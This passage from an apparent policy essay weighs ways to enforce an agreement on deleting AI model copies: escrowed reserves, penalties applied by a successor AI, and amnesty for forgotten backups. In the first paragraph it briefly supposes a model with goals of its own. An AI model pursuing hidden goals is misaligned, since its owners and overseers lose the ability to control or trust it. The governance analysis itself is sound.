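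A reserve removes the most respectable motive for cheating, because a government that wants insurance can have it legally. But if opening the vault requires both sides' keys, the reserve is useless in the crisis it exists for. If either side can open its own vault, the guards can only raise the alarm, and the rival has only as long to respond as it takes to drive the copy to a data centre and load it. Putting the vaults on a remote island, far from any large group of chips, would add hours or days. A reserve also does nothing about a government that wants a secret copy for attack, and it would be a bad idea for any model whose owner suspects that it has goals of its own.

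Penalties built into the successor would help with the slow response that Woolf describes. The successor would cut a cheat's share of its services on agreed evidence, so no president would have to find the political will to act. But if it mistakenly turned against an honest party 5% of the time, that party would expect to lose 5 by complying, in the units used earlier. Each side would also have a reason to plant evidence against the other. Small penalties that grow with the evidence look safer than Dai's complete change of sides. Neither kind would work against a power that was ready to seize the successor's chips on its own territory.

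Amnesty for late disclosure covers copies that nobody meant to keep. Suppose a technician finds a forgotten backup of the flagship model four years after the deletion deadline. If reporting it would expose her government to the full penalty, her superiors will be tempted to keep it or quietly destroy it. Albania could report its forgotten chemical weapons in 2002 without becoming an outcast, and an AI agreement should make a similar admission easy.

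Under an unlimited amnesty, a government could keep a copy for years and confess without penalty just before inspectors arrived. The parties could limit the amnesty to governments that report a copy before anyone has asked about the site, and only if the machine's records suggest that nobody has run the model since the deadline. Those records would be easy to forge for a copy on a loose drive. The parties might still prefer to forgive a few liars, since inspectors would probably never have found the copies reported under an amnesty.
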